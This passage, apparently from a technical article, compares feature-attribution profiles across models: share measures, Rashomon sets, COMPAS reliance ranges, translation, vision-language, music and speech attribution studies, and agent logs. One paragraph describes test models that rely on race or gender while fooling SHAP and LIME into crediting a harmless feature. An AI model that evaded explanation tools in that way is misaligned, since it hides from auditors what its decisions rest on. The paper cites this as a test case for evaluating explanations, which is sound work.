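Attribution scores for a model that generates text usually explain the model's own answer, so two models' scores may explain different answers. One can instead give both models the same answer and explain its total log-probability. The total is better than the average per token, which depends on how many tokens each model splits the answer into. But one of the models may never have given that answer itself. Keeping only the inputs where both models give the same answer avoids this problem, but it discards the cases where they differ most.

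### Raw scores and shares

Even when everything matches, a channel's share can change while its effect stays the same. Here are invented mean absolute scores, in the same units, for three versions of the robot's model:

| Model | Camera | Microphone | Camera share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| B | 4 | 4 | 50% |
| C | 8 | 2 | 80% |

The camera changes the output by the same amount in models A and B, but its share is 80% in A and only 50% in B because the microphone has a larger effect in B. Models A and C have the same shares, although both channels have twice the effect in C.

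The same could be true of the hospital's notes. If the notes score 4 in both models while the other channels' total rises from 6 to 12, their share falls from 40% to 25%. Reporting both raw scores and shares is therefore best. If the two models' outputs have no common unit, only the shares are comparable, and a fall in share doesn't show that a channel's own effect has fallen.

### Measures of the difference between profiles

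The simplest measure is the difference in one channel's share, such as the 15 points for the notes. It ignores all the other channels. For whole profiles p and q with n channels, there are several common measures:

- *Spearman's rank correlation* is 1 − 6Σdⱼ²/(n(n² − 1)), where dⱼ is the difference between channel j's ranks in the two profiles. It is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse order.
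- *Top-k overlap* is the fraction of the k largest channels that both profiles share.
- *Total variation distance* is ½Σ|pⱼ − qⱼ|, the amount of share that would have to move between channels to turn one profile into the other.
- *Jensen–Shannon divergence* compares each profile with their midpoint, m = (p + q)/2:

$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q) = \tfrac12\sum_j p_j \log_2\frac{p_j}{m_j} + \tfrac12\sum_j q_j \log_2\frac{q_j}{m_j}$$

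It runs from 0 for identical profiles to 1 for profiles with no channel in common. These measures can contradict one another, as two invented pairs of profiles show:

| Profiles (%) | Rank correlation | Top-2 overlap | Total variation | Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90, 6, 3, 1 and 40, 30, 20, 10 | 1 | 100% | 50 points | 0.22 |
| 27, 26, 24, 23 and 23, 24, 26, 27 | −1 | 0% | 6 points | 0.003 |

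The first two profiles rank the inputs in the same order but describe very different models. The other two are nearly identical, yet their rank correlation is −1, the lowest possible value.

Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about measures based on order and sign in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*. None of these measures can distinguish a linear model with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 from one with weights of 0.5 and 0.3, although the relative importance of the two inputs differs.

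Top-k overlap also ignores the order within the top k and everything below it. Some overlap is due to chance, since two random lists of the top 10% of features share 10% of their entries on average. The two distances count every channel but treat all channels as equally unrelated, so moving 20 points of share from one heart-rate device to another counts as much as moving them from heart rate to age. If the profiles consist of shares, doubling every raw score changes none of the four measures.

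### Comparing the models input by input

Two profiles can match even if the models differ on every input. In the earlier example, model A switched between text and image while model B always used both equally. Each had a mean text share of 50%, but their text shares differed by 50 points on every input. It is therefore worth reporting both the difference between the models' averages and the mean absolute difference between their shares on the same input.

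Shared inputs also make the comparison more precise. If an input with unusually long notes raises the text share in both models, subtracting one share from the other cancels most of the increase. Suppose each model's share has a standard deviation of 12 points across inputs, and the two models' shares have a correlation of 0.8. With 100 independent inputs per model, the standard error of the difference between the mean shares is about 0.8 points if both models get the same inputs and 1.7 points if they get separate samples. Separate samples would need to be five times as large to be as precise as shared inputs.

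### Model class reliance

Two models can be equally accurate and still have different profiles. Researchers call a set of near-equal models a *Rashomon set*, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same encounter. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, measure how much reliance can vary within such a set. They start with a version of permutation importance that is a ratio instead of a difference:

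$$\mathrm{MR}(f) = \frac{\text{expected loss of } f \text{ with the channel shuffled}}{\text{expected loss of } f \text{ on the original data}}$$

This is the *model reliance* of f on the channel. A value of 1 means that shuffling does no harm, and 2 means that it doubles the loss. The Rashomon set R(ε) contains every model of a chosen type whose expected loss is at most ε above that of a reference model. *Model class reliance* is the range of MR within that set:

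$$\Bigl[\min_{f \in R(\varepsilon)} \mathrm{MR}(f),\ \max_{f \in R(\varepsilon)} \mathrm{MR}(f)\Bigr]$$

An invented example shows how wide this range can be. Suppose the hospital's two heart-rate devices always agree, so x₁ = x₂ = x, with variance 1. The outcome is x plus independent noise, also with variance 1. Take all models of the form wx₁ + (1 − w)x₂, with w between 0 and 1. Every one of them predicts x and has an expected squared error of 1. Shuffling the first device replaces x₁ with another patient's reading x′, which adds w(x′ − x) to the prediction and 2w² to the expected error. So

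$$\mathrm{MR} = 1 + 2w^2$$

The range is 1 to 3, even though the models make identical predictions on real patients. Fisher and colleagues note that correlated inputs widen the range in this way, and they also define a conditional version that shuffles a channel only among cases where the other inputs match. In this example, the conditional version equals 1 for every w, because the first device provides no information that the second lacks.

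If the maximum is low, no good model of this type relies much on the channel, so the hospital could drop it with little loss in performance. A high minimum means that every good model of this type relies on the channel.

Fisher and colleagues used this to study COMPAS, a proprietary score for a defendant's risk of reoffending. They couldn't inspect COMPAS itself, so they considered a flexible class of models that predict its scores for violent reoffending. The data covered 3,373 defendants in Broward County, Florida. They allowed a loss about 10% above that of their reference model:

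| Inputs shuffled together | Reference model | Range over good models | 95% interval for the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race and sex | 1.09 | 1.00 to 1.56 | 1.00 to 1.73 |
| Age, prior offences, felony charge | 2.78 | 1.77 to 3.61 | 1.62 to 3.96 |

Shuffling race and sex raises the loss of any good model in the class by at most 56%, while shuffling the other three inputs raises it by at least 77%. Fisher and colleagues conclude that race and sex are probably not the dominant factors in COMPAS. This seems reasonable, though the two ranges overlap slightly once they include sampling error. The conclusion also depends on the class containing a good model that relies on race and sex, or on unmeasured stand-ins for them, as much as COMPAS does. Nobody outside the company can check this.

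They showed how to compute the range for linear and kernel models but left neural networks as an open problem. Training many networks and recording the spread is a practical substitute, but it can miss models at the ends of the range that training rarely finds.

### Disagreement on single inputs

Two 2026 studies measured how much feature attributions for the same input differ between models of similar accuracy. The first, *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, March 2026), used 24 tabular datasets from areas such as medicine, finance and criminal justice. It trained four tree-based models and a logistic regression on each dataset, with average accuracies between 79% and 83%. It then compared the SHAP scores of each pair of models on every test input where all five models predicted the same class.

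In 35.4% of the 93,510 comparisons, the rank correlation was below 0.5. It averaged 0.676 for two tree-based models and 0.415 for a tree-based model and the logistic regression. A further comparison included neural networks:

| Pair of models | Mean rank correlation | Correlation below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear and linear | 0.827 | 6.7% |
| Tree and tree | 0.717 | 10.0% |
| Neural and neural | 0.552 | 34.4% |
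| Linear and tree | 0.525 | 40.1% |
| Linear and neural | 0.509 | 46.9% |
| Neural and tree | 0.509 | 48.8% |

Thackshanaramana attributes the disagreement mainly to the type of model. Trees can represent interactions between inputs, so a feature's SHAP score can depend on the values of other features, which can't happen in a linear model.

This is a plausible cause, but the main comparison doesn't isolate it. It used TreeSHAP for the tree-based models and KernelSHAP for the logistic regression, so the attribution method changed along with the model type. When LIME was used for every model, on five of the datasets, the gap between tree–tree and tree–linear pairs was 0.078, compared with 0.261 in the main study. Thackshanaramana suggests that LIME hides some of the difference because it fits a linear model around each input.

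Another test fixed the training data and varied only the random seed. Pairs of XGBoost models, which are tree-based, had a correlation of exactly 1.000. Thackshanaramana takes this as evidence that training randomness explains none of the gap. But XGBoost doesn't sample rows or columns at random by default, so the different seeds probably produced the same model each time.

The second study is a better test of randomness. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 neural networks on three tabular and two image datasets. In one pool only the initial weights varied, in another only the order of the training data, and in a third only the *dropout*, which switches off random neurons during training. In a fourth, all three varied. They then measured how much the most important features overlapped between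 pairs of similarly accurate models that predicted the same class for the same input.

On tabular data, explanations generally overlapped least when the models started from different initial weights, and were more alike when only the data order or the dropout changed. The pattern was similar for four attribution methods, including integrated gradients and LRP. The differences were smaller on images, but those networks also had a different architecture, so the cause is unclear.

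Agreement can be much lower. *Rashomon in the Streets* (Spieker, Betten and colleagues, 2025) trained models to predict a car's actions in real driving scenes and measured their agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 if all models rank the features identically and close to 0 if the rankings are unrelated. Averaged over scenes, W was 0.32 for 100 tree-based models and 0.07 for 32 graph neural networks, equivalent to average correlations between two models of about 0.31 and 0.04. The models agreed more on the few most influential features.

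### How much disagreement survives pooling

All three studies compare explanations of single inputs, so their figures don't show how far pooled profiles differ. If model A's share exceeds model B's by a fixed gap plus a random amount that varies by input, pooling averages out the random amount but leaves the gap. The pooled profiles could therefore be either similar or very different, given the same 35.4%.

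In *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, Balfaqih and Arief (2026) compared pooled profiles directly. They trained six types of model, 100 times each, to predict from 47 features whether a shipment of medical supplies travels by air or by land and sea. Average accuracy ranged from 83.3% to 86.8% across the six types. For the first 20 runs of each type, they computed KernelSHAP scores and averaged each feature's absolute scores over 100 test shipments.

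After averaging over the 20 runs, the rank correlations between types of model were high, from 0.83 to 0.98, but mostly because the same majority of features barely mattered in any of the models. For the top five features, the average Jaccard similarity (the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either) was only 0.44, or about three features in common. One pair of models had only one in common, while another had all five.

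Retraining the same type of model also changed its profile. The top-five similarity between runs was 0.80 and 0.76 for the two tree-based types, but only 0.38 for the least stable neural network. Two runs of that network differed about as much as two different types of model. Some of this variation is sampling error, because each run also used a new split of the data and the explanations covered different shipments.

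By comparing one old model with one new one, the hospital can therefore learn how those two models differ, but it would need to train each architecture several times to learn whether the new one generally relies less on notes. *Can we Agree?* (2023) also compared pooled SHAP profiles of similarly accurate models and found that the profiles agreed more when there was more training data, so small datasets need particular care.

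Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that some of this instability is unavoidable. Suppose two inputs are interchangeable in the data, like the two heart-rate devices. Some training runs will produce a model that relies more on the first, and others a model that relies more on the second. A ranking that stays the same across runs and allows no ties must put one input first, so it will be wrong for some of the models. They found unstable rankings in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed.

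Their remedy is to average the pooled scores over at least 25 training runs and report a tie if the difference between two features is small compared with its variation. If the difference averages 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.10 over 25 runs, its standard error is 0.10/√25 = 0.02. The average is only one standard error from zero, so the two features tie. *Partial Order in Chaos* (2021) instead keeps only the orderings on which all good models agree, because averaging can hide disagreement. If every model ranks notes above age but the models disagree about age and heart rate, it would report only that notes rank above age.

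Both remedies describe what good models have in common. But the hospital runs one particular model, and that model's profile can be correct even if another training run would produce a model with a different profile.

Pooling related inputs into one channel can also help. In the heart-rate example, the devices' mean absolute SHAP scores are proportional to w and 1 − w, so each score can range from zero to their combined total, but that total is the same for every model. Pooling related inputs wouldn't remove the disagreement in the freight study, where some models relied more on the destination country and others more on details such as weight and quantity.

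### Faulty explanations or different models?

When two models make the same predictions but their explanations disagree, the explanations may be unreliable. It seems odd to tell a patient that age was decisive in one model and blood pressure in the other. Alternatively, the models may really work differently, in which case matching explanations would be wrong.

Balfaqih and Arief favour the second reading. When they replaced each model's own top five features with average values, the predicted probability changed by 18.3 percentage points on average, compared with 4.7 for random features. This shows that the scores identify features the models use. It is weaker evidence that the models differ, because both models might respond similarly to either model's top features. A stricter test would also replace model A's top features in model B's inputs, to see whether A's prediction changes more.

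Rawal and colleagues argue that explanations should match when models use the same mechanism and differ when they don't. They tested this with ten models that, on real inputs, decide almost entirely by a protected attribute such as race or gender. The models behave differently on unrealistic inputs, which causes SHAP or LIME to attribute their decisions to a harmless feature. The resulting disagreement with an honest model's explanation comes from an error in the explanation.

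The AXE test checks how well the features an explanation ranks highest predict the model's output, using only real inputs similar to the one being explained. In the paper that introduced it, AXE scored the correct explanation higher for all ten models. Of two older tests that alter the inputs, one failed for three of the models and the other for seven.

However, AXE uses only the model's predictions on recorded inputs, so if two models make identical predictions on those inputs, it gives any explanation the same score for both. It therefore can't distinguish such models even if one uses only the first heart-rate device and the other uses only the second. Interventional SHAP can, because it changes one device's reading and leaves the other unchanged.

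Whether that difference matters depends on which cases might occur in future. The two devices have always agreed so far, but if the first one breaks, only one model's predictions will go wrong, and the hospital would want to know this in advance. A difference that appears only for a newborn with an 80-year-old's medical history can be ignored. The staff could test the channels where the two models' scores differ most by making the same realistic change to both models' inputs, such as simulating a failed device or substituting another patient's notes. If the model with the higher score for a channel also changes its output more, the models really do differ in how much they rely on it.

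## What has pooling shown about translation, vision-language and speech models?

Pooled scores are easiest to interpret when researchers change one thing about a model and keep the architecture, inputs and attribution method the same. Voita and colleagues did this for translation in 2020. Their models are small by current standards, but their study is still one of the best controlled. Later studies of images and music mostly compared finished models that differ in many ways.

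### Translation

A translation model generates one token at a time, using the source sentence and the *prefix*, the part of the translation it has already generated. Sometimes a model produces fluent text that has little to do with the source. Researchers call this a hallucination and usually attribute it to too much influence from the prefix.

To measure that influence, Voita and colleagues trained English-to-French models and used LRP to divide the score of the most likely next token between the two channels. LRP keeps the total constant, so at every step t

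$$R_t(\text{source}) + R_t(\text{prefix}) = 1$$

The first translated token has no prefix, so the source gets 100% of the attribution. The source's share then falls as the translation grows, and drops sharply at the end-of-sentence token.

Because of this fall, longer translations have a lower average source share. If the share started at 100% and lost one point per token (an invented rate), its mean would be 95% over an 11-token translation and 80% over a 41-token one from the same model. Voita and colleagues avoided this problem by averaging over 1,000 sentence pairs of equal length, for example 20 source tokens and 23 target tokens. They also measured the entropy of the source scores, which is low when a few source tokens get most of the relevance.

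The shares appear as curves, so the findings are directions of change rather than percentages. As training data grew from 1 million to 30 million sentence pairs, the source generally received a larger share, concentrated on fewer tokens.

The source share was higher when the model continued its own translation than when it continued a human one, perhaps because its own translations are simpler. It fell steeply when the prefix came from an unrelated French sentence, even if the prefix was only one token long. The remaining source relevance was spread widely over the source sentence.

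The training objective provides the most direct link to hallucination. In standard training, the prefix is always correct, but in use the model has to continue its own, possibly faulty, text. This mismatch is called *exposure bias*. Earlier in 2020, Wang and Sennrich had suggested that it makes models rely too much on the prefix. They had also found fewer hallucinations after *minimum risk training*, in which a model learns from whole translations it generates itself, and so from its own prefixes. But they hadn't measured how much the models relied on the prefix.

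Voita and colleagues compared this method with standard training and with two versions of *word dropout*, which replaces 10% of the tokens on one side with random ones during training:

| Change from standard training | Source share, model's own prefix | Source share, unrelated prefix |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum risk training | higher | highest of all the models |
| Random words in the translation | higher | higher |
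| Random words in the source | about the same | lower |

The word dropout results make this more convincing. With an unrelated prefix, the LRP share moved away from whichever side had become less reliable, as one would expect if the scores track reliance. If the shares only reflected how noisy the training was, random words on either side should have had a similar effect.

The link to hallucination is still indirect, because Voita and colleagues didn't count hallucinations in their own models. They found that minimum risk training raises the source share, and Wang and Sennrich found that it reduces hallucinations. Minimum risk training also changes more than the prefixes, since it rewards the quality of whole sentences, and that might reduce hallucinations in a different way.

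The scores also have limits. They explain whichever token the model ranks first, which after an unrelated prefix may be a word that continues that prefix. It would be natural for the prefix to get most of the credit for such a word. Because the scores are shares, a lower score for the source may only mean that the prefix had a stronger effect. A more direct test would swap the source sentence, record how often the next token changes, and check whether the translations that change least are also the ones with hallucinations.

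The shares also changed direction during training. For the model trained on 1 million pairs, there were three stages:

1. The source share fell, and relevance became concentrated on fewer tokens in both channels. Most of the change happened here.
2. The source share rose again, and relevance spread out.
3. The source share slowly fell while the model converged.

The scores were close to their final values after about 20,000 training batches. With 20 million pairs, relevance slowly became more concentrated again in a fourth stage. Two models' profiles may therefore differ only because one stopped training early.

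### Images and captions

The first MM-SHAP results, from 2022, are also mainly of historical interest. Parcalabescu and Frank tested six models that score how well a caption matches a photograph. Four of them were versions of one model, ALBEF, fine-tuned for different tasks. The main test was VALSE, a benchmark that pairs each photograph with a correct caption and a *foil*, a caption with one phrase changed so that it no longer fits. These are the averages over its categories, such as counting, actions and spatial relations:

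| Model | Text share, correct captions | Correct caption scored above the foil |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 50.7% | 64.0% |
| LXMERT | 41.9% | 59.6% |
| ALBEF, image search (MSCOCO) | 60.9% | 73.6% |
| ALBEF, image search (Flickr30k) | 60.6% | 72.1% |
| ALBEF, locating objects | 56.0% | 66.0% |
| ALBEF, answering questions | 62.4% | 50.7% |

Parcalabescu and Frank conclude that vision-language models differ in whether they rely more on images or text, whereas earlier studies had suggested that they all favour the same one. They describe CLIP as balanced, LXMERT as relying more on images and ALBEF as relying more on text.

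The ALBEF rows come closest to a controlled comparison. Fine-tuning for question answering gave a text share 6.4 points higher than fine-tuning for locating objects. The question-answering version had also lost the ability to match captions to ordinary photographs, accepting 99.9% of the correct captions but also every random one. Accuracy-based measures would be of little use for such a model, whereas MM-SHAP still gives a figure. However, there are no scores for ALBEF before fine-tuning, so it isn't clear which versions' text shares changed, or whether they rose or fell.

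The kind of input can matter more than the model. On 1,500 photographs from MSCOCO, a large collection of captioned images, the text shares were:

| Model | Correct caption | Random caption |
|---|---|---|
| LXMERT | 35.5% | 62.8% |
| CLIP | 50.3% | 52.9% |
| ALBEF, image search (MSCOCO) | 63.4% | 54.3% |

LXMERT's share differs by 27 points between correct and random captions, more than the gap between any two models on VALSE. In a log with equal numbers of correct and random captions, its mean share would be 49%, and it would look as balanced as CLIP. So LXMERT can fairly be called visual only on captions that fit or nearly fit the photograph.

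On VALSE, text shares did not correlate with accuracy and barely varied when accuracy did. LXMERT's accuracy was 69.2% in a category where the correct captions have small numbers, but 42.6% in one where the foils have them, which is designed to catch models that prefer the numbers they saw most often in training. Its text share was nearly the same in both, at 47.3% and 46.4%. Parcalabescu and Frank see this stability as a strength, because the score is meant to measure reliance whether or not the answer is right. But a measure that responds weakly to everything would also look stable. MM-SHAP may be such a measure, since it hardly distinguished a model that needed only the image from one that needed only the text in the planted test by Hasić and colleagues.

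### Models that write answers

In 2024, Parcalabescu and Frank extended the method to four models that generate text, each with 7 billion parameters. On VQA, a set of questions about photographs, the text shares were far higher than before:

| Model | Text share when answering |
|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | 97% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | 89% |
| BakLLaVA | 87% |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 85% |

In the 2022 study, LXMERT had a text share of 51.5% on VQA and ALBEF had 66.7%. The newer models' higher text shares may partly reflect relying less on images, since each was built around a language model that had already learned from text alone. But the measurements also differ. The text channel now includes the instructions, and masking part of an instruction can change the answer for reasons unrelated to the image. The 2024 pooling rule also averages signed scores over the words of an answer, so the image's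 effects on different words can cancel out.

A model with a text share above 85% may still be able to use the image. When asked whether single VALSE captions fitted their photographs, mPLUG-Owl3 was right 76% of the time, against 50% for guessing, which would be hard to achieve from the captions alone. BakLLaVA rejected every caption and so scored 50%. But when given the correct caption and the foil together, it picked the correct one 83% of the time. This suggests that it chose the more plausible sentence, which doesn't require using the photograph.

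The text share also depends on what the model is writing. It was 1 to 30 points lower when the models explained their answers than when they gave them. The drop was larger when the models reasoned before answering than when they justified an answer afterwards. This is better evidence than the comparison with 2022 because it compares each model with itself, although explanations are longer and leave more room for cancellation.

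Small differences between datasets deserve less attention. On a version of the GQA question set balanced to weaken verbal clues, three of the models had text shares of 90%, 96% and 90%. Parcalabescu and Frank describe this as an increase that fits the stronger verbal clues in the original GQA. But stronger clues in the original should make text shares lower on the balanced version. With only 100 inputs per dataset, shifts of one to three points could easily be chance.

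They leave open why these models favour text. It could be their training, their architecture or the clues in the questions.

### Music

Morais and Fuentes asked in 2025 whether models that answer questions about music really listen to it. Morais and Fuentes used MuChoMusic, a multiple-choice test with four options per question, and limited their experiments to the roughly 70% of its 1,187 questions that come with short clips. They chose the best and the second-worst model on the test:

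| Model | Accuracy | Audio share |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Audio | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| MU-LLaMA | 0.30 | 0.50 |

The better model has the lower audio share, but two models are too few to establish a general relationship. Within each model, audio shares did not differ consistently between right and wrong answers.

The test itself may explain why using the audio doesn't help. Morais and Fuentes cite work showing that language models given no audio score about as well on it. Two of the four options are often clearly unrelated to the question, so a model that rules them out and guesses between the other two would get 50%, which is higher than Qwen-Audio's score.

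MU-LLaMA's 0.50 may not reflect balanced use. Noise in the scoring could explain its strong negative scores and its high scores, which were scattered even for questions about a single sound. Even if the scores are real, the positive and negative ones may cancel, leaving the clip as a whole with little net effect on the answer.

Scoring the same clips again with new random orders would help to tell noise from real effects. If the same windows came out positive each time, the model would be responding to them, but if the signs changed at random, the 0.50 would mostly be noise. Until someone does this, "diffuse" describes the result better than "balanced".

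Qwen-Audio's scores were smaller but easier to interpret. When it answered that a piece contained a bell, positive scores for the word "bell" lined up with the moment the bell sounds, and the same happened with other questions about a single sound. The researchers found only 13 such questions, searching by hand, so these examples can't be used to estimate how often this happens. The bell example also had high scores on an unrelated piano note. Still, a low share concentrated on the relevant sound is better evidence that a model uses the audio than a high share spread over the whole clip.

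Morais and Fuentes also asked Qwen-Audio to describe clips freely, and reported that its audio share "increased to 0.73%". They almost certainly meant 0.73, or 73%, because the shares in this study run from 0 to 1 and 0.73% would be a large fall from 0.23.

Part of this rise may come from how they divided the input. They kept the same number of audio windows as in the multiple-choice task, but a request to describe a clip is probably much shorter than a question with four options and a worked example. If there were 100 audio windows and 25 text tokens with equally large scores, the audio share would be 80% because of the counts alone. The result shows that the task can change the share a great deal, but not how much of the change comes from the model relying more on the audio.

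### Speech with lip video

Speech recognisers that use both sound and video of the speaker's lips allow a better controlled test, because researchers can add noise to a recording without changing anything else. In 2026, Cappellazzo and colleagues did this with six such recognisers, raising the noise, usually the babble of other voices, until it had ten times the power of the speech (a signal-to-noise ratio of −10 dB).

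On LRS3, a set of TED talks, the audio share was 63–73% for most models with clean sound and 38–46% for five of the six models at −10 dB. The share at −10 dB was higher than the researchers expected, because they thought models would depend mainly on the lips in such noise. The sixth model, Auto-AVSR, stayed near 57% at every noise level, probably because it combines sound and video with fixed weights.

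The results for LRS2, a set of BBC recordings, are more varied:

| Model | Audio share, clean | 0 dB | −10 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-AVSR | 65.4% | 62.2% | 46.0% |
| Omni-AVSR | 59.9% | 57.3% | 42.7% |
| Auto-AVSR | 56.5% | 56.3% | 55.3% |
| Whisper-Flamingo | 94.7% | 93.1% | 88.3% |

Whisper-Flamingo's audio share at −10 dB was 88% on LRS2 but 40% on LRS3. Cappellazzo and colleagues suggest this is because the model's lip-reading component had been fine-tuned on LRS3 but not on LRS2. That is plausible, but it counts against their conclusion that these patterns come from a model's architecture, not the dataset.

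The shift towards video in noise is the study's best-supported finding, since each model is compared with itself. On LRS3, the shift was about 30 to 34 points for Whisper-Flamingo and AV-HuBERT, and 19 to 25 points for the three models built on a language model. Music and everyday sounds caused smaller shifts and fewer errors than babble. At −10 dB, 2.6–7.8% of words were wrong with those noises and 26.3–40.9% with babble. In the two models checked, recordings that were hard to transcribe had much the same audio share as easy ones at the same noise level.

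The audio share can also change within a sentence. In clean sound, Whisper-Flamingo's share rose from 65% in the first fifth of the transcript to 71% in the last, and Omni-AVSR's rose from 63% to 72%. AV-HuBERT's changed by less than 3 points. These figures come from only the 20 longest recordings. They compare audio only with video, because the words the model has already written are always present and get no score.

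Cappellazzo and colleagues also removed each channel completely, but only with clean audio. Removing the video hardly changed the error rate, while removing the audio raised it 10- to 100-fold for most models. The increase was smaller for AV-HuBERT and Omni-AVSR, which had also learned to read lips without sound.

At first sight this seems to contradict the attribution scores, which give video 27–37% of the total for most models in clean sound. But a channel can get a substantial share even if removing it does almost no harm. Here is an invented example, with the log-probability of the correct word as the output:

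| Channels present | Log-probability |
|---|---|
| audio and video | −0.1 |
| audio only | −0.2 |
| video only | −6 |
| neither | −10 |

Removing the video worsens performance by only 0.1, but adding video when the audio is absent improves it by 4. The Shapley value averages these two effects, giving video (0.1 + 4)/2 = 2.05 and audio (5.9 + 9.8)/2 = 7.85, so video's share is 21%. The removal test shows that video is nearly redundant when the sound is good, while the share also reflects how much video would help if the sound were missing.

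The removal test would be more useful at −10 dB, where it could show whether an audio share of 38–46% is too high. The share would be too high if errors fell without the noisy audio, but not if they rose. The shares alone can't settle this because they don't depend on whether the transcript is correct. The four models that had never learned to lip-read without audio would probably do very badly if it were removed. Random error in the scoring may also have pushed the low shares up towards 50%.

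### What channels provide alone and together

A share always divides the credit between channels, even when neither could have earned it alone. In June 2026, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*, used a method that keeps joint effects separate. It starts from *mutual information*, the number of bits by which knowing an input reduces uncertainty about the model's answer. For a text and an image, the total has four parts:

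$$I(\text{answer};\ \text{text, image}) = U_{\text{text}} + U_{\text{image}} + R + S$$

The two U terms are *unique* information, which only one channel provides. R is *redundant* information, available from either channel, and S is *synergy*, available only from both together.

Three invented models show what a single share leaves out:

| How the model answers | Text alone | Image alone | Both | Type of information |
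|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports one fact from each channel | 1 bit | 1 bit | 2 bits | unique |
| Reports a fact that both channels contain | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | redundant |
| Reports whether a switch in the text and one in the image differ | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit | synergistic |

If we divide the information between two players with Shapley values, the text gets

$$\phi_{\text{text}} = U_{\text{text}} + \tfrac12 (R + S)$$

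and the image gets the same expression with its own U. All three models therefore have a text share of 50%. Yet losing the image would cost the first model half of its information, the second model nothing and the third model everything. No single share can express this, because it puts redundancy and synergy, which have opposite consequences, into the same term.

Measuring the information from the text alone, the image alone and both together gives three equations for four unknowns, so the method needs one more definition. It defines synergy as the information the pair actually provides minus the least it could provide if the text and image were paired differently but each kept its own relationship to the answer. Fang and colleagues hide the text or image by replacing its internal representation with random values of similar size, and use a small neural network to estimate the minimum.

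They applied this to 20 vision-language models on six benchmarks, mainly to check earlier work by Xiu and colleagues. These are some of the results, in bits except for the last column:

| Model | Benchmark | Synergy | Unique to text | Accuracy lost without the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MMStar | 1.12 | 0.58 | 14.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MMMU | 0.35 | 0.72 | 2.1 points |
| Gemma3-12B | MMStar | 0.18 | 1.68 | 1.1 points |
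| Gemma3-12B | MMMU | 0.03 | 1.85 | 0.3 points |
| Gemma3-12B | POPE | 0.53 | 0.49 | 1.6 points |

MMStar's questions were chosen to require the image, MMMU's are college-level, and POPE's are about whether an object is in the picture. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gets most of its information from combining image and text on MMStar, but from the text on MMMU. Gemma3-12B relies heavily on text on MMStar and MMMU, but not on POPE. Fang and colleagues conclude that how much a model relies on each input depends on the benchmark as well as the model.

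Information unique to the image was below 0.03 bits for every model on every benchmark, yet removing the image lowered many models' accuracy by 7 to 15 points. The image contributes almost entirely through synergy with the text, probably because a picture of a dog can't help a model choose between A and B without the question and the options.

Across the 20 models, synergy correlated strongly with how much accuracy the models lost without the image. The rank correlations were about 0.8 or more on MMStar, POPE and a third benchmark, MMBench. The models come from only seven families, so this is weaker evidence than 20 independent models would provide. Gemma3-12B on POPE is a clear exception. It had nearly as much synergy as Qwen2.5-VL-7B (0.57) but lost 1.6 points of accuracy, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost 10.1.

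The sizes of the estimates are also doubtful. A yes/no answer can carry at most 1 bit of information, but the four terms for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on POPE sum to 1.17 bits, and those for Gemma3-12B sum to 1.38 bits. For LLaVA-OneVision-7B on MMBench, the paper gives the information unique to text as 0.85 bits in one table and 0.63 bits in another. The broad contrasts between models and benchmarks are more believable, because the accuracy losses mostly agree with them.

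Fang and colleagues' main experiments used three models that take video, audio and text. They kept the question fixed and divided only the information from video and audio. On questions about music videos meant to require both, video provided 1.25–1.42 bits of unique information, audio provided 0.55–0.65, and synergy was only 0.21–0.32. The visual channel provided almost nothing on its own in the image experiments but the most here, where the question was already given, so a channel's unique contribution depends on what else the model has.

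They interpret the low synergy as a weakness of the models, but it may also reflect the questions. Removing the audio lowered accuracy by only 1.6 to 4.0 points on the questions meant to need both channels, compared with 13 to 26 points on questions about sound. If video is often enough to guess the answer, even a model that can combine the two channels well would often not need to.

Benchmarks often allow such shortcuts. *Multi-modal Data Spectrum* (Madaan, Muhunthan and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 of them by giving models a random image or a random question and measuring accuracy. Only four required both the image and the question for models to do clearly better than with random inputs. On GQA, models given the right question but a random image still scored 26 points higher than when both were random. On MMBench, models given the right image but a random question scored 41 points higher.

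The MMBench result seems to contradict Fang and colleagues, who found almost no information unique to the image on the same benchmark. The results probably differ because Fang and colleagues hid all of the text, including the answer options. In Madaan and colleagues' examples, the model still receives the options and picks the one that fits the image. So whether the image is useful by itself depends on whether the options count as part of the text or as a separate channel.

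Reliance also varied within benchmarks. On a set of questions about everyday photographs, models without the right image did little better than chance overall, but they did well on questions about where one object is relative to another. The broad patterns were similar across four models released between May 2024 and late 2025. A profile from a public benchmark is therefore a poor guide to what the hospital's own model relies on. A profile computed on its own patients would be better, ideally with a separate one for each kind of case.

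## What do pooled scores show about agents that act over many steps?

An agent's actions partly determine which inputs it receives next. A hospital has the same patients whichever risk model it runs, but a robot that turns left receives different inputs from one that turns right. Two agents can therefore respond to every input in the same way and still have different pooled scores, because their logs contain different inputs.

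In an invented example, robots A and B both use a camera and a microphone. For both, the camera's share of the attribution is 80% in bright rooms and 20% in dark ones. A spends 90% of its steps in bright rooms and B only 30%, so the camera's mean share is 74% for A and 38% for B. A therefore seems to rely far more on its camera, but the gap comes entirely from where the robots go.

### Scoring each agent on both logs

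The remedy is to run each agent's model on its own log and on the other's. The table also includes a robot C, which visits the same mix of rooms as B but has a camera share of only 60% in bright rooms:

| Model | Camera share on A's log | Camera share on B's or C's log |
|---|---|---|
| A | 74% | 38% |
| B | 74% | 38% |
| C | 56% | 32% |

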